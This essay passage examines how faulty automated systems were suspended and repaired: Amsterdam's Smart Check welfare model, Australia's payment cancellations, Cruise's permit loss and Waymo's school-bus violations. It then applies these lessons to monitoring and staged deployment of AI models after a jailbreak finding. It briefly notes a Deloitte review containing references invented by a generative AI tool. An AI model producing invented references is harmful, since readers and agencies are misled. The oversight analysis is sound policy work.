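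An outside review found that the welfare algorithm of another Dutch municipality, Nissewaard, gave different results from the same input (Tweede Kamer, 2021), and the municipality stopped using it. This finding was easier to act on because people can see the fault without agreeing on a definition of fairness.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, picked out new welfare applications that deserved investigation. It used only 15 pieces of information, none of them gender, nationality or age, and a type of algorithm that is fairly easy to understand.

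The city tested the first version on recent applications without letting the results affect anyone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how it treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
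| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, no realistic model can equalise all four. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. If an auditor reports only that a system "is biased", the engineers can choose whichever measure is easiest to fix.

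The engineers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, and the city began using the model on live applications. This pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports. An enforcement employee checked each result, according to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. But the people the model flagged now faced real investigations, which could include home visits and requests for bank statements.

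The repaired model was still biased. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. It was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Flagging people at too low a score probably caused part of the problem and would have been easy to change, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

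The city announced in late November 2023, about three months after the pilot ended, that it was shelving the project. The delay did little harm because the pilot had a fixed end, so the model was no longer screening anyone. If the model had kept running until the city decided, it would have screened every new applicant during those three months.

Caseworkers went back to doing the first screening, although the city had earlier found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model had replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could not compare their results on the same applications. Sending a random tenth of applications to caseworkers throughout would have been better, because it would have shown whether ending the pilot made screening fairer or just brought back the caseworkers' bias.

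Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022, about 20 months before the city dropped the project, a council representing benefit recipients asked it to do so. The council was the only one of these bodies whose members might be affected by the system's errors. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It did not predict the reversed bias, so the outcome doesn't prove that its reasoning was right.

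### Australia's automatic penalties

Since 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. The case is still useful because the fault was in how an automated system applied the law.

In April 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel people's payments in certain cases, but the software kept cancelling the payments without anyone exercising that discretion. The employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, 27 months after the law changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way before the pause. That averages about 36 people a month.

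To find this fault, an auditor had to compare the program with the current law, and someone should have done that on the day the law changed. An accuracy test would not have revealed the fault, because the software could have identified every missed obligation correctly and still have cancelled the payments unlawfully.

The department later extended the pause to other penalties while reviews continued. The cancellations needed no substitute, because pausing them meant that people kept their payments. Many suspensions are hard because the system provides something people need, but this system only took things away. The pause was incomplete, however, because temporary holds on payments continued under the framework. A hold can leave someone without money for food or rent even if the payment arrives later.

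The department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for one of the reviews, which examined the framework. Deloitte found defects in the system and no clear link between its rules and the law, but its report also contained invented references, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool. It corrected the report in October 2025 and agreed to refund part of the fee. The main findings did not change, but an agency that wanted to keep its system running could have used the false references to dismiss the real defects.

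### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country that week. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

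Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. On those figures, a regulator could reasonably have let the fleet keep running for a few weeks during the repair, perhaps with an order to disable the pull-over manoeuvre after any collision.

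But the department also said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. It said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the impact but not of the dragging that followed. Cruise disputed this at the time. A law firm it hired later found that staff had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but that internet problems had interfered with showing it and staff had failed to mention the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

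A regulator has to rely on the company for much of what it knows about a fault, including, in this case, Cruise's estimate of one crash in at least 10 million miles. After Cruise left out the most important fact about the crash, officials had little reason to accept its other figures. Prompt, complete notice might not have prevented a suspension, but would probably have shortened it.

#### Safety drivers as an interim measure

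The department let Cruise keep its permit for testing with safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel while the software drives and take over if something goes wrong. Cruise stopped this testing too, then resumed it in Phoenix in spring 2024 and returned to California that autumn, starting with human-driven cars.

A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. Anyone in the driver's seat would have known that the car had just hit a person, and braking takes no specialist knowledge. Knowing when to brake is much easier than deciding whether a benefit refusal is correct, because the driver can see the danger without relying on information from the system.

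But safety drivers get bored. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber for not supervising its drivers properly. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two employees in each car. This strengthened oversight but was expensive, and in an emergency each employee may expect the other to act.

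Safety drivers also remove most of the financial reason for a driverless taxi. This makes them a good interim measure in one way, because the company has a strong incentive to finish the repair, but it may run out of money or give up before then. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California, so Cruise never properly tested the repaired software in a large driverless fleet.

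### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, several of Waymo's driverless taxis failed to do so. A car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus in September, and the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about one and a half a week.

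Waymo changed its software in November and in December filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. The fleet kept running throughout, because a "recall" in American vehicle law can be a repair sent over the internet.

Austin's school district reported further violations after the November update and again after the recall, so neither had fixed the fault. The district had counted more than 20 violations by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. None of the violations reported by then had injured a child, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

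Waymo had a reasonable argument for not stopping the whole fleet. By its own figures, its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If those figures are right, replacing every Waymo trip with an ordinary taxi could cause more injuries than it prevents.

The school district had made a much narrower request. It asked Waymo to stay off Austin's roads while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, until it had fixed the fault. Waymo declined. Its overall safety record was a weak reason to refuse, because the fault was concentrated in a few hours of the day, when the people at risk were children. Passengers could have taken another taxi. Waymo could have lifted the restriction after a few weeks without a violation, and that record would have been far better evidence than its own tests. I consider this the clearest missed opportunity in any of these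 cases.

The school district could only ask for a suspension, because Texas law prevented local governments from regulating driverless cars. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not issue the permits that let a taxi service operate. In California, Cruise had needed a permit, which the state could take away within a day.

### What carries over to AI models

Repairs that look good in the developer's own tests can fail in use, as they did in Amsterdam and Austin. The same risk applies to AI models, whose uses are more varied than welfare applications or city driving. A result such as Anthropic's 99 per cent block rate for the Fable 5 jailbreak is therefore better treated as grounds for returning the model to use under monitoring than as proof that the repair has worked.

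Cruise's experience with its regulator should also apply to AI companies. Government testers can check some of what a company says about a jailbreak, but the company holds the logs, so officials still depend on it to report honestly what has already happened.

Other lessons depend on the suspended system having a ready fallback, which AI models often lack. Rotterdam could draw names at random, Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, and a Cruise passenger could call another taxi. A model with hundreds of millions of users has no single fallback. A student can switch to another chatbot in a minute, while a hospital that has built the model into its records system may need weeks. The provider usually can't tell how many customers are in the hospital's position, so it can't estimate the disruption from a suspension as easily as Rotterdam could have.

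Harm from a model is also harder to count. Austin's school buses carried cameras that recorded passing cars, so the district could check Waymo's repair without asking Waymo for data. Crashes leave police reports, and cancelled payments leave records. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, often only the user and the provider have a record of it, and both may be unaware that the advice was wrong. The closest substitute for the bus cameras would be an outside auditor with continuous access to a sample of conversations, but that access would raise privacy problems that bus cameras do not.

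Even an accurate count of violations doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of encounters. Nineteen violations would be a much higher rate if Waymo's cars had met 200 stopped buses than if they had met 20,000. The district could use its cameras to count the cars that failed to stop, but Waymo was better placed to know how many had stopped correctly. A company that wants to keep a faulty system running should have to publish that figure.

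California's permit system is the hardest part of its approach to copy for AI models. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. It could take away Cruise's driverless permits and leave the supervised one, so Cruise already had a route back. No American agency issues permits like these for AI models, and the export controls that the government used against Fable 5 set out no such route.

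An AI provider could still adopt similar stages in its own policy. A model might begin with the company's testers, move to approved customers and then to the public, with a written test for each step. After a critical finding, the model would move back one or more stages and have to pass the same tests again to return. However, the company could rewrite its own policy during the suspension, which it could not do with a permit.
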